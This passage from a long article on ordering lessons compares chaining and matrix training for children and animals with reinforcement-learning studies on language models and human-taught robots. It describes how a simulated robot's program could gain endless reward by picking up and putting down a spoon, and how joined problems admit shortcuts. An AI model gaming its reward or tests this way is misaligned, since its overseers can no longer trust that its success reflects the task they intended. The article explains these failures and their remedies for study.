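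The strongest alternative trained the model to copy the same solutions and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. With equal computing, PrefixRL's final success rate on the training problems without prefixes was more than three times as high, a lead of over 45 percentage points. PrefixRL also matched the alternative with half the computing. Both comparisons include the computing used to find the first solutions. On new competition problems, single-try success rose from 38.2 to 61.3 percent on AIME and from 29.2 to 49.4 percent on HMMT. Prefixes from a different model, Qwen, worked about as well.

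Because the model practiced with and without prefixes, these results don't show whether practice with prefixes alone is enough. Setlur and colleagues tested this separately by training only on problems with prefixes, within a set range of lengths. Success rose first at the practiced lengths, then with shorter prefixes, and eventually with none. They call this back-generalization. When the model saw only very long prefixes, the improvement took much longer to reach the unaided problems, but it was measurable after 800 training steps.

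Enquist's basic model could not produce this result, because in it, practicing the last step gives value to the situation just before it but does not change what the learner does in earlier situations. For example, a child who has only practiced pressing two slices together will not start opening jars. A language model uses the same network for every step of a solution, so an adjustment that improves the last steps can also change how it handles the first ones.

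Two small experiments support this explanation. In one, Setlur and colleagues trained the model on prefixes of a single problem and searched its answers for the names of theorems. At first, about 90 percent of its answers to the prefixed problem mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which many of the prefixes also mentioned. During training, this share fell and another theorem, initially in fewer than 2 percent of answers, became more common. The same shift appeared in answers to the problem without a prefix, so the model was not just learning to reproduce what it had read.

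In the other experiment, the model practiced one hard problem while its input contained a related problem and its solution. Afterwards it could solve the practiced problem within four tries 63 percent of the time, and the related one 60 percent of the time. Ordinary training on the practiced problem alone reached 18 percent. An unrelated problem in the input gave no such benefit. The experiment used only three problems, so it is hard to know how closely related two problems need to be.

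Setlur and colleagues also prove that adding prefixed problems does not change which policy is best, as long as the prefixes come from correct solutions that some policy of the same kind could produce. They construct a worst case in which ordinary training needs exponentially more attempts as solutions get longer. PrefixRL avoids this by learning the end first and working back, which is the same argument as the comparison of 1,024 guesses with 20. In practice, PrefixRL mixes all prefix lengths from the start of training, so the model is more like a squirrel that finds nuts in various states than a child whose teacher works back one link at a time.

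### How chains break

One weak step can make a learner often fail a sequence, even if they do the other steps well. If a child does four steps correctly 95 percent of the time and a fifth only 60 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, the child will complete the whole sequence 49 percent of the time. Perfecting the four stronger steps would raise the completion rate to 60 percent, while improving the weak step to 95 percent would raise it to 77 percent. A teacher who records only whether the child finished will not know which step to practice. In *Oral Hygiene in Children with Autism*, clinicians taught toothbrushing as 12 steps by forward chaining. After training, the children still had more trouble with brushing left and right and with the final steps, such as spitting, than with brushing up and down.

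A learner may also do a step only when the result of the previous one looks the way it did in training. In backward chaining, the child has always received a slice that the teacher spread neatly, and may hesitate over a lumpy one of their own. The teacher can prevent this by prompting the learner through the untaught steps too. Kobylarz and colleagues (2020) compared versions of backward chaining, and learners reached mastery soonest with this one, according to Behaviorist Book Club's summary. It may work partly because the learner practices each new step on the results of their own earlier ones.

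Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, found a similar narrowing in language-model agents that shop in WebShop. They started each agent near the end of a recorded successful purchase and gradually moved the start back. In each group of eight attempts, they counted how many different situations the agent reached after its first few actions. The average fell from 4.08 to 2.21 during this stage. Late in the stage, the agent was mostly following a single route, and all eight attempts led to the same situation in 46 percent of groups.

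The agent then trained from the ordinary start, where its own choices led to situations that the recordings did not contain. The average rose to 6.68 and later settled at 4.92. With this extra stage, 74.7 percent of purchases succeeded, compared with 68.8 percent without it. *PolicyIK* (2026) trains a robot arm near its goals at first, then adds long movements without waiting for a separate stage. These begin after a tenth of the training and make up half of all attempts after a fifth.

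Du and colleagues raised success further, to 80.2 percent, by changing how the agent earned credit. The program had the agent try two continuations from each situation it reached, then credited the earlier actions with the success rate of those continuations. This success rate plays the same role as w in Enquist's equations. An agent gets credit for reaching a promising situation even if it then buys the wrong thing.

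## Teaching subskills separately and combining them

A child who learns to make a sandwich practices the steps in the order they will always come. Many other tasks require combinations of known skills that the learner has never practiced, and there are too many combinations for a teacher to cover. With 25 skills, there are 625 ways to use two in a row and 15,625 ways to use three. Teaching the skills separately saves a lot of work, but only if the learner can then combine them in ways it hasn't practiced.

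### A pigeon, a box and a toy banana

In 1984, Robert Epstein and colleagues gave pigeons a problem that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had set chimpanzees about seventy years earlier. A toy banana hung out of reach, and a box stood some distance away. As the researchers report in *"Insight" in the pigeon*, some of the birds had learned to push a box toward a green spot and, in separate lessons, to climb onto a box already under the banana and peck the banana. These birds had also learned that jumping or flying at the banana earned nothing. They had never had to move a box to climb on it.

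In the test, these birds at first looked back and forth between the banana and the box. Within minutes, they pushed the box toward the banana, stopped when it was underneath, climbed onto the box and pecked the banana. Birds with other training failed. Some had learned to climb and peck but not to push. Others had learned to push but not toward any target, and they pushed the box around aimlessly.

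Epstein explained the solution as a product of this training. Both the banana and the green spot had come before food, so a bird used to pushing boxes toward the spot might push one toward the banana. Once the box was under the banana, the bird faced the same scene as in its climbing lessons and did what it had learned to do there. On this account, a learner combines separately taught skills when finishing one puts it in a situation like the one where it learned the next.

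Ellen and Pate (1986) replied in *Is insight merely response chaining?* that a performance assembled from trained pieces is not the insight Köhler had in mind. Cook and Fowler (2014) trained pigeons in a similar way, varied the test, and concluded in *"Insight" in pigeons: absence of means–end processing in displacement tests* that the birds did not treat the box as a means of reaching the target. This criticism matters even to a teacher who does not care whether the solution is called insight. A bird that pushes the box only because the scene resembles its lessons will probably fail when the scene changes, even if the same plan would still work.

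### Filling in a grid

Language teachers use a more systematic method called matrix training. The teacher lists one kind of word down the side of a grid and another across the top, teaches a few of the combinations, and tests the rest. For example, a child who can already name four animals and four actions might learn to describe four pictures:

| | Jumping | Eating | Sleeping | Waving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
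| Cat | Teach | Test | Test | Test |
| Dog | Test | Teach | Test | Test |
| Bear | Test | Test | Teach | Test |
| Frog | Test | Test | Test | Teach |

If a child has learned "dog" and "jumping" in separate word pairs and then says "dog jumping" for a picture of a jumping dog, the child has combined the words without being taught that pair. With four animals and four actions, teaching four pairs that cover all the words may let the child produce 12 more descriptions, and with ten of each, teaching ten pairs may add 90.

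Frampton and colleagues (2016) tried this with five autistic children in *The use of matrix training to promote generative language with children with autism*. The children knew the nouns and verbs separately. After learning the diagonal of one grid, four could describe the untaught combinations in that grid and in another grid the researchers had not used for teaching. The fifth needed lessons on the diagonals of several grids.

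The diagonal is a poor choice if the child does not already know the words. The cat in these lessons always jumps, so the child could learn "cat jumping" as a name for any picture of a cat and ignore what the cat is doing. The teacher can prevent this by also teaching "cat eating", "dog sleeping" and "bear waving", which makes seven lessons and leaves nine combinations to test. The cat now appears with two actions, and eating appears with two animals, so the child has to attend to both the animal and the action.

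### Small errors in long tasks

A learner may know how to combine skills and still fail because the skills are unreliable. Suppose a learner does each step correctly with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result. The learner then completes all *T* steps correctly with probability *p*^T. The table shows this probability as a percentage.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps |
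|---|---|---|
| 90 | 35 | 4 |
| 95 | 60 | 21 |
| 99 | 90 | 74 |
| 99.9 | 99 | 97 |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 95 to 99 percent more than triples the success rate over 30 steps.

A teacher can also compare a learner's results with the formula's prediction. If a learner is 95 percent accurate on single steps but completes only 20 percent of ten-step tasks, unreliable steps alone do not explain the low completion rate. The learner may not know how to pass a result from one step to the next, or the steps may be harder in the middle of a task than they are alone. A learner that notices and corrects its errors will do better than the formula predicts.

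### Training on parts and training on wholes

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared practice on parts with practice on wholes. They describe a task as a diagram with a point for each use of a skill and an arrow wherever one step needs the result of another. They used three kinds of structure:

- **A single-skill chain** repeats one skill, such as inserting numbers into a list one after another. The main difficulty is staying accurate for long enough.
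- **A multi-skill chain** mixes skills, such as inserting and deleting, so the learner also has to switch between them.
- **A branch-merge graph** splits a task into parts that the learner works out separately and then combines. The learner has to find results from much earlier in its work.

The chains used five ways of storing data, including simple lists. In a single-operation problem, the model might start with the list [1, 2, 3] and insert a 4 at position 2. Positions count from zero, so the answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a sequence problem, the model might then have to delete the number at position 0 and insert a 5 at position 1, ending with [2, 5, 4, 3].

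The branching task was to build a segment tree, which repeatedly splits a list in half and records facts about each piece, such as the largest sum of neighboring numbers. For the list [3, −1, 4, −6], the largest such sum is 3 − 1 + 4 = 6. These three numbers span both halves, so the model has to add the largest sum at the end of the left half (2) to the largest sum at the start of the right half (4).

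The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on whole tasks. They trained both with GRPO and rewarded only correct final answers. The training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths up to 30.

On the single-skill chains, practice with single operations improved those operations but helped only slightly with whole sequences, while practice with whole sequences improved both. On the multi-skill chains, the model trained only on single operations did little or no better than the original model at whole sequences, however many switches they contained. The model trained on whole sequences did much better at them, and was about as good at single operations as the model trained only on those. Two other small models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern.

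The gap was largest on the segment trees. The original model already did the single operations almost perfectly, but even after practicing them, its success rate was nearly zero on all but the smallest whole trees. Practice with whole trees helped considerably, although success still dropped sharply as the trees grew.

Two features of the experiment may make practice on parts look worse than it is. The researchers gave both models the same number of training rounds, but a whole sequence contains several operations, so the model trained on sequences got more practice. The model trained on single operations could already do them almost perfectly for the segment trees, so practicing them with GRPO may have hardly changed it. Its failure still shows that being able to do the single operations was not enough.

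He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the difference. Let *e* be the error rate on single-operation problems. The probability of failing a whole task is then at most

C × e

where C measures how poorly the single-operation problems cover the situations that come up in whole tasks. For each situation, divide the number of times it is expected to occur in a whole task by its share of the practice problems. C is the largest of these ratios. If the practice problems match the whole task perfectly, C equals the number of steps, so a 5 percent error rate limits failure on a ten-step task to 50 percent. (With independent errors, it would be 40 percent.) If one situation comes up in every whole task but in only one practice problem in a thousand, C is at least 1,000. A learner could then get 99.9 percent of the practice problems right and fail every whole task.

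In branching tasks, a learner must also choose between two branches when both are ready to work on. Single-operation problems don't involve this choice, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee that the learner can complete the whole task.

It is easier to infer skill at the parts from success on whole tasks than the reverse. If an error in the first step always ruins the final answer, a learner that completes 90 percent of whole tasks must get the first step right at least 90 percent of the time. This minimum applies only to the situations in which whole tasks begin, but it does not fall as tasks get longer.

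The researchers also ran a small test of a practical skill, writing the commands a language model uses to run other programs. They trained one model on 300 requests that each needed one command, and another on 300 that each needed several. The model trained on requests needing several commands did well on both kinds, while the other did well only on requests needing one.

Practice on whole tasks also had limits, helping only modestly with tasks that needed new skills, such as organizing points in two dimensions instead of one, or recognizing the same problem in a story about patients booking appointments.

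### Whether reward can teach a model to combine skills

The model trained on whole tasks may have learned to combine its skills, or it may have become better at something it could already do. Researchers disagree about which usually happens in reinforcement learning.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They wrote 25 small operations on strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_15 puts brackets around every letter, and func_16 deletes any character that repeats the one before it. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b». The reverse order gives «a»«a»«b», because once the brackets are in place, no two neighboring characters match.

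The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned the operations one at a time. It wrote solutions with the definitions provided, and the researchers then trained it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed. In the next stage, they gave it only the operations' names, trained it on one set of operations, and tested it on combinations from another set. The table shows the percentage of test problems it solved after different kinds of training.

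| Practice in the second stage | Two operations | Three operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single operations | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |
| Copying its own correct solutions to pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 |

The model that practiced single operations got about 90 percent of them right. If independent errors had been its only problem, it would have solved 81 percent of pairs and 73 percent of triples. But an analysis of its wrong answers shows that it ignored the combination in more than half of its attempts at triples, for instance by working out only one operation. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it no longer did this, and most of its remaining errors came from getting a single operation wrong.

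The ability to combine skills also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A model that had learned the puzzle's basic skills solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. After practicing combinations of string operations, it solved 35 percent, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model with the same string practice but no basic training in Countdown failed completely.

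Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, report a result that they acknowledge is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic in a system of 11 numbers with scrambled names. The model first copied worked solutions, then practiced by reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts, where each later part needed the answer to an earlier one. Reinforcement learning substantially improved the model's success when the worked solutions included some two-part problems, but brought no improvement when they covered only separate problems.

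*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) also found that models needed worked examples of combinations. The models saw grids of colored squares before and after a change and had to write a program that made the change from a set of 119 basic operations. After copying only one-operation programs, a model solved none of the two-operation problems, and reinforcement learning did not help. But as the number of worked examples of two-operation programs rose from 0 to 250, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 0 to 33.6 percent.

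In *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. Its success rate on the separate skills often rose sharply, but its success rate on the combined problems barely changed for most pairs. The best two pairs gained 7.5 and 15 percentage points on the combined problems. When the researchers replaced one skill in these pairs with a related one, the gain shrank, and when they replaced both, it often disappeared.

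### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate practice on parts from practice on combinations. OMEGA's model practiced only parts, as did the weaker models in the experiments by He and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, and all of them had trouble with tasks that combined the parts. OMEGA therefore provides little evidence on whether practicing some combinations would help with others, as Yuan and colleagues also point out.

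OMEGA's combinations also ask for more than using one skill after another. In one example, the model practices finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. A model that applied its training directly would find that the first polynomial has the real root 1 and the second has 2 and −2. It would miss the common factor, because x² + 1 has no real roots. The model also needs the idea that polynomials have factors, as whole numbers do, which neither kind of practice teaches. In another pair, the model had not mastered one of the parts, matching patterns of letters, where its success rate had risen only from 6 to 22 percent.

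The conflict between the results of Yuan and colleagues and those of Krishnamurthy and colleagues is harder to explain, because both groups used reinforcement learning on combinations. The most likely reason is that their first steps differed in size. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could already solve sometimes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from separate problems to problems with at least three parts, which their model may never have solved. The worked two-part examples may have helped by making the first successes possible.

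They could test this explanation by running reinforcement learning on two-part problems without giving the model any worked examples of them. If the model learned, the two results would agree. If it didn't, the cause might be that their model is much smaller, or that copying the same 2,048 solutions up to 20 times had left it with a fixed habit of stopping after one problem.

Ma and Anand's task is also harder to begin because a model that writes a program for a grid has to find which operations to use and in what order, while Yuan and colleagues' model is told both. The 119 operations form 14,161 ordered pairs, though many do not fit together. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, a 2025 study of models that learn from examples in their input, similarly found that models need to recognize that a task combines skills and match each skill to the right step.

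Models can sometimes learn even when they have to find the combination themselves. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers, using only reinforcement learning. They left out every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including its four-number extensions. Before training, the smallest model could produce these patterns but rarely used them on puzzles where they worked. During training, it learned to use them successfully, starting with the three-number pattern. It had probably learned the arithmetic before the experiment, and it could find some solutions by chance, so it had successes to learn from.

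A model's earlier training may matter in ways that tests of single skills miss. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. During reinforcement learning, the model first became more reliable at the basic rewrites and then combined several of them into single, larger steps. This depended on whether the earlier training had organized the rewrites into procedures that reduce a string step by step.

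Researchers also disagree about whether these improvements are new abilities. If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. In Ma and Anand's experiment, it caught up by 256 attempts. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of reinforcement learning on five-operation problems grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. These results are compatible because Ma and Anand's model had already copied combined examples, while Yuan and colleagues' model had not and so had more left to learn from reinforcement learning.

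All of these models are small and far less capable than the leading systems of 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to which skills the best models can combine. The comparisons between kinds of practice are more useful, especially where several models show the same pattern.

### Making combined problems from old ones

Combined practice requires combined problems, which may take a lot of work to write. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) make them automatically from problems that already have answers. If the answer to one problem is 7 and another problem contains the number 1, their program calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 with Y, and adds the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." The model has to solve the first problem before it can solve the second.

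Joining problems also makes those that have become too easy useful for training again. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems, it soon solved about three quarters of them on every attempt, so it no longer learned anything from those. Joining easy problems makes them harder, so the model fails some attempts again.

The table shows average scores, in percent, on tests of mathematics and other subjects. The method in the last column uses the same number of problems as ordinary training.

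| Model | Ordinary problems | Joined problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.2 | 40.7 |

The gains of two to three points are more believable than the largest model's gain of 11.5. With ordinary training, the largest model scored lower on mathematics than the smallest, so its ordinary run may have gone badly. The smallest model's average rose to 34.4 when the researchers moved it from single problems to pairs during training, and to 36.4 when they then added problems with three parts.

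A model that remembered the second problem could answer the joined problem without solving the first, because Y always equals the number it replaced and so the second problem's original answer stays the same. The improvement on unfamiliar tests suggests that the models did not mainly learn this shortcut, but a developer who reuses familiar problems should check for it.

Ma and Anand measured how much shortcuts reduce a model's ability to solve two-step problems. A shortcut is a single operation that replaces both steps, as when a half turn gives the same result as flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally. The researchers kept the number of worked examples at 100 and increased the share that had a one-step solution. The model solved 14.7 percent of new two-step problems when 16 percent of the examples had a shortcut, but only 3.6 percent when 77 percent did. A teacher should therefore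 check that each combined problem needs all of its parts. The teacher should also check the examples the learner sees, since a few badly chosen grids can make a one-step program look correct even when the real rule has two steps.

### How much to combine, and what to hold back

No study has compared a full range of mixtures, so the best share of combined practice is unknown. The experiments suggest that a learner should first practice the parts until it is fairly reliable, and that the teacher should then test it on pairs of them. If it sometimes succeeds, rewarded practice on pairs is probably enough. If it never succeeds, it needs worked examples of pairs, or another kind of temporary help, until it does.

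Once a learner can earn rewards on combinations of skills, combinations should probably make up much of its practice, because practicing them also maintains the individual skills. Keeping some single-skill practice seems to do little harm. Yuan and colleagues' model did about as well on longer combinations when half of its practice problems were single operations as when all of them were pairs. Teachers can also use single-skill problems to find which skill is weak when the learner fails a combination.

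Learners that have practiced pairs of skills still need practice on longer tasks. Ma and Anand's models solved only 1 percent of three-step problems after learning from one- and two-step examples. Adding 250 three-step examples raised the success rate to 9.2 percent, and adding 500 raised it to 10.6. With 500 examples, success on two-step problems also rose, from 20.4 to 28.2 percent, but success on four-step problems stayed below about 3 percent. A teacher who has tested a learner only on pairs knows little about how it will perform on ten-step tasks.

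The teacher also has to keep some combinations out of training, to test whether the learner can combine skills in general or has only learned the combinations it practiced. If the teacher chooses these at random, a skill may lose most of its appearances as the first or second step. With six skills, there are 30 ordered pairs of different skills. The teacher can arrange the skills in a circle and hold back the six pairs in which a skill is followed by its clockwise neighbor. Each skill then still appears four times as the first step and four times as the second in the 24 practice pairs, so if the learner fails on a held-back pair, the cause is unlikely to be a lack of practice with either skill in that position.

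The held-back pairs must also stay out of longer tasks, because a learner that practices A, then B, then C has practiced A followed by B. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by removing a whole family of patterns, including the larger patterns that contained the held-back one.

It is best to test new pairs of skills separately from longer sequences. A learner may be able to repeat a familiar procedure for more steps but not combine skills in a new way, or it may combine new pairs but lose track after five steps. Park and colleagues' smallest model practiced on puzzles with only three or four numbers, yet it solved 68 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 percent of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts.

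The shape of a combination matters as well as its length. Among four-number solutions whose last operation was division, that model's answers were correct 88 percent of the time when each side of the division used two numbers, 77 percent when the left side used three and the right side one, and only 61 percent when the left side used one and the right side three. In a pattern such as A/(B − C/D), the model has to write the division sign before the complicated denominator. A test set made mostly of sums would not reveal this weakness, and common ways of generating Countdown puzzles produce far more sums than divisions. A teacher who chooses held-back combinations should therefore include every shape the learner will meet in use and report the results for each one.

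## How people order lessons, and what automatic teachers change

The methods described so far are ways for a teacher to choose the next lesson. Most people who train a dog or a household robot don't follow a written method, and researchers have watched what they do instead. The main studies date from 2006 to 2018 and used simple machines, so they are better evidence about people's habits than about what today's systems can learn.

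### Clear cases first

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant laid out photographs of common objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labeled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". The participant then held up cards one at a time and told the robot whether each object was graspable, using as few cards as seemed necessary. Participants did not know that the robot learned nothing and only turned its gaze toward movement.

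Two theories of teaching made opposite predictions. In the first, the teacher uses the smallest set of examples that leaves only one possible answer. Here, that takes two cards, one for the least graspable object that still counts as graspable and one for the most graspable object that doesn't. In the second, called curriculum learning, the teacher starts with clear cases and moves toward doubtful ones.

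Nobody started near the boundary. Twenty participants began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with something else. Fourteen then worked inward from both ends, 14 worked along the row, and three showed only graspable objects. Participants used about eight cards on average, four times the minimum. All three who showed only graspable objects were among the 16 participants allowed to explain themselves in their own words. But even if that freedom had no effect on how they taught, chance would put all three in that group about one time in eight.

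Khan and colleagues suggest that clear cases help a learner that does not yet know which feature matters. In their model, every object has a position between 0 and 1 on each feature, and an object is graspable if its position on one particular feature is above 1/2. The learner picks a feature and a cutoff at random from all those that fit the examples so far. If the teacher shows a graspable object at position *a* on the relevant feature and an ungraspable one at position *b*, the learner's expected error rate is

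R = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

Here *c* is the distance between the two objects on all the other features, added together. The error is lowest when

a = [√(c² + 2c) − c + 1] / 2 and b = 1 − a

If there are no other features, *c* is 0 and the best examples lie at the boundary. With nine irrelevant features, *c* is 3 on average and the best positions are 0.94 and 0.06. A wide gap on the relevant feature makes the learner more likely to choose that feature. Further examples rule out the wrong features, so the best pairs move toward the boundary. For an eight-card lesson, the formula gives pairs at 0.94 and 0.06, then 0.82 and 0.18, 0.70 and 0.30, and finally 0.61 and 0.39.

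The irrelevant features could be spurious cues, and the model gives a reason not to rely on two examples. However, the researchers developed the model after seeing the data, and it does not explain why 14 people worked along the row. The model also predicts that people would start at the boundary if the objects differed in only one way, a prediction Khan and colleagues planned to test.

### Lessons for a virtual dog

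In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2018), a virtual dog had to follow commands that combine several concepts, such as "move the red bag to the yellow room". Participants recruited online chose practice tasks from a grid of 16 simulated homes to prepare the dog for a harder command. A program then trained the dog with reward and punishment while they watched. Everyone had to revise their lessons at least once, and the average plan had 3.4 tasks.

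After these lessons, the dog needed less feedback to learn the final command than it did from scratch. With the simulated trainer that participants had watched, it needed less feedback in total, even counting the feedback given during the lessons. The researchers analyzed the plans of 80 people after excluding 15 others, who had finished in under five minutes or had twice chosen just one practice task. Excluding the second group may have made the results look better, since some of those people may have sincerely thought one task was enough.

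People vary more in other parts of their teaching. In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions For Natural Interactive Task Learning* (2021), participants taught a program to build a wall of blocks of one color. Some mainly gave information and checked what the program had learned, others built on concepts they had already introduced, and the lessons differed in length. *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment* (2022) let people change the difficulty while a machine trained on tasks that took up to 10 million steps, with promising results. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) found very little research on how people design such lessons.

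### When praise means "do this next"

People also give rewards for reasons that a learning program is not designed for. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, fill a tray and put it in the oven. Participants could not give orders, but they could send a score from −1 to 1 at any time, and could click on an object to attach the score to it. The instructions described the scores as feedback. All but one participant taught the task successfully.

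Many of them used the scores to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 praised the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Eight people gave more than half of their object scores to objects other than the last one Sophie had used. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing a click on an object as a way to say "this is what I'm talking about".

About 70 percent of the scores were positive, and most participants already favored praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing little right. They also gave more scores per action as training went on. Several said they had realized that their feedback was working, even though Sophie did not react at once. Early scores would have helped the learning program more than later ones.

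Sophie's program treated every score as a reward for what had just happened. If Sophie had just put down the eggs and a participant praised the flour, meaning "take this next", the program credited the praise to putting down the eggs.

This misreading can also create a loop that earns endless reward. Suppose a teacher gives a score of 1 whenever Sophie picks up the spoon, meaning "yes, now stir", and nothing when Sophie puts it down. Sophie's program counted a reward at 75 percent of its value for each step of delay. Picking up the spoon and putting it down forever is therefore worth

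1 + 0.75² + 0.75⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75²) ≈ 2.29

If finishing the cake takes ten more actions and earns a reward of *R*, picking up the spoon once and then finishing is worth 1 + 0.75¹⁰ × R. This is better only if *R* is at least 23. A person watching would probably stop praising the agent for picking up the spoon after a while, but a program that gives the same scores automatically would not.

A designer who writes the rewards in advance can prevent the loop with potential-based shaping, which gives each situation a value and rewards the learner for changes in that value. If holding the spoon is worth 1 and not holding it is worth 0, picking it up earns 0.75 × 1 − 0 = 0.75, and putting it down earns 0.75 × 0 − 1 = −1. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as −0.75 and cancels the gain.

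*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) describes several other ways to interpret a person's scores. A system called TAMER learns to predict the score a person would give each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction without adding up later scores. A robot already holding the spoon therefore gains nothing by putting it down to earn praise for picking it up again. Another method treats a score as a judgment of how much better or worse an action was than the learner's usual behavior. This suits a teacher who praises a new achievement and stops once it becomes routine. A program that treats scores as ordinary rewards would count the end of the praise as a loss.

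In the next version of the game, Thomaz and Breazeal gave the teacher a separate way to guide the robot. Right-clicking an object made Sophie favor actions involving it. In a second paper, also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) report that guidance significantly improved several measures of learning. A separate button for encouragement also made people less likely to use the scores to encourage the robot.

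Baraka and colleagues note that learning programs still often treat teachers as constant and reliable, although people change their methods and get tired or frustrated. Language can prevent some of the confusion, because an instruction like "take the flour next" is hard to mistake for a score. People are also now used to instructing chatbots in words, so repeating the Sophie experiment might give different results.

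### A language model as the teacher

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-5.5 as a teacher that writes advice for a much smaller student model during reinforcement learning. The advice goes into the student's input, while the reward still comes only from the task. The student gets its tasks at random, and the teacher changes the help that comes with them rather than their order.

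The teacher can write a strategy for a whole type of task, such as heating food, or give a hint for a single task. The mixed-outcome formula implies that strategies help most on tasks the student sometimes solves, while hints help most on tasks it never solves. Zhang and colleagues used hints only in mathematics, as solution prefixes.

The teacher revises the help every ten training steps. At step 30 of one run on the household game ALFWorld, the student could solve 27 percent of held-out tasks without advice, but only 6 percent of the heating tasks. The teacher made six of the 15 queries it was allowed, which can return success rates, individual attempts, all the attempts at one task, or its own earlier decisions. It found that in four failed heating attempts, the student took 38 actions involving the coffee machine or the stove and none involving the microwave, the only thing in the game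 that heats food. In tasks with a lamp, the student kept entering a command that the game rejects and never turned the lamp on. In tasks with two objects, it sometimes tried to move both at once.

The teacher wrote new advice for each problem, such as telling the student to go to the microwave and ignore the coffee machine. The system tested new advice on the held-out tasks before using it in training. The table shows the student's success rates in percent.

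| Task | No advice | Current advice | New advice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 6.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 | Use it |
| Lamp | 26.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | Use it |
| Two objects | 13.3 | None | 10.0 | Drop it |

Each figure comes from 30 games, so the heating advice came out three games ahead and the two-object advice one game behind. A test this small can reveal seriously harmful advice, but it cannot reliably show which of several similar versions is best.

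By the next update, unaided success on heating tasks had risen from 6.2 to 16.7 percent. It had risen more on cleaning tasks, from 21.6 to 47.4 percent, although the teacher had not changed the advice for those. Ordinary training therefore explains part of the improvement. The teacher removed the lamp advice three updates later and the heating advice four updates later.

### Gains when the advice is gone

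Zhang and colleagues tested the final models without advice or hints. The table shows average scores in percent. For graphics-chip programs, the score is the share of tasks for which the model wrote a correct program within three tries.

| Task | Training without scaffolds | AutoScaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 86.7 | 93.9 |
| Answering questions with a search tool | 42.1 | 46.1 |
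| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics, Nemotron-1.5B | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| Writing programs for graphics chips | 47.0 | 50.0 |

Most of the comparison scores come from earlier papers, so small differences in setup could affect the results. On ALFWorld, AutoScaffold's average weights the six kinds of chore equally, but the earlier score does not. With equal weights, the earlier score would be 84.6, which would make AutoScaffold's lead slightly larger. In the search task, the student trained on two sets of questions but improved about as much on five others, so it learned more than how to handle the training questions.

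On mathematics, automatic design saved human work but hardly improved results. SAGE, which adjusts hints using human-written rules, scored 70.0 percent with the same Qwen model.

Zhang and colleagues also compared AutoScaffold with QuestA, which uses a fixed timetable. QuestA reveals half of each worked solution for the first 100 training steps and a quarter after that. AutoScaffold started from the same partial solutions, but its teacher could change their length for each problem. AutoScaffold reached 62.4 percent after 350 steps, while QuestA reached 61.1 percent after 1,100.

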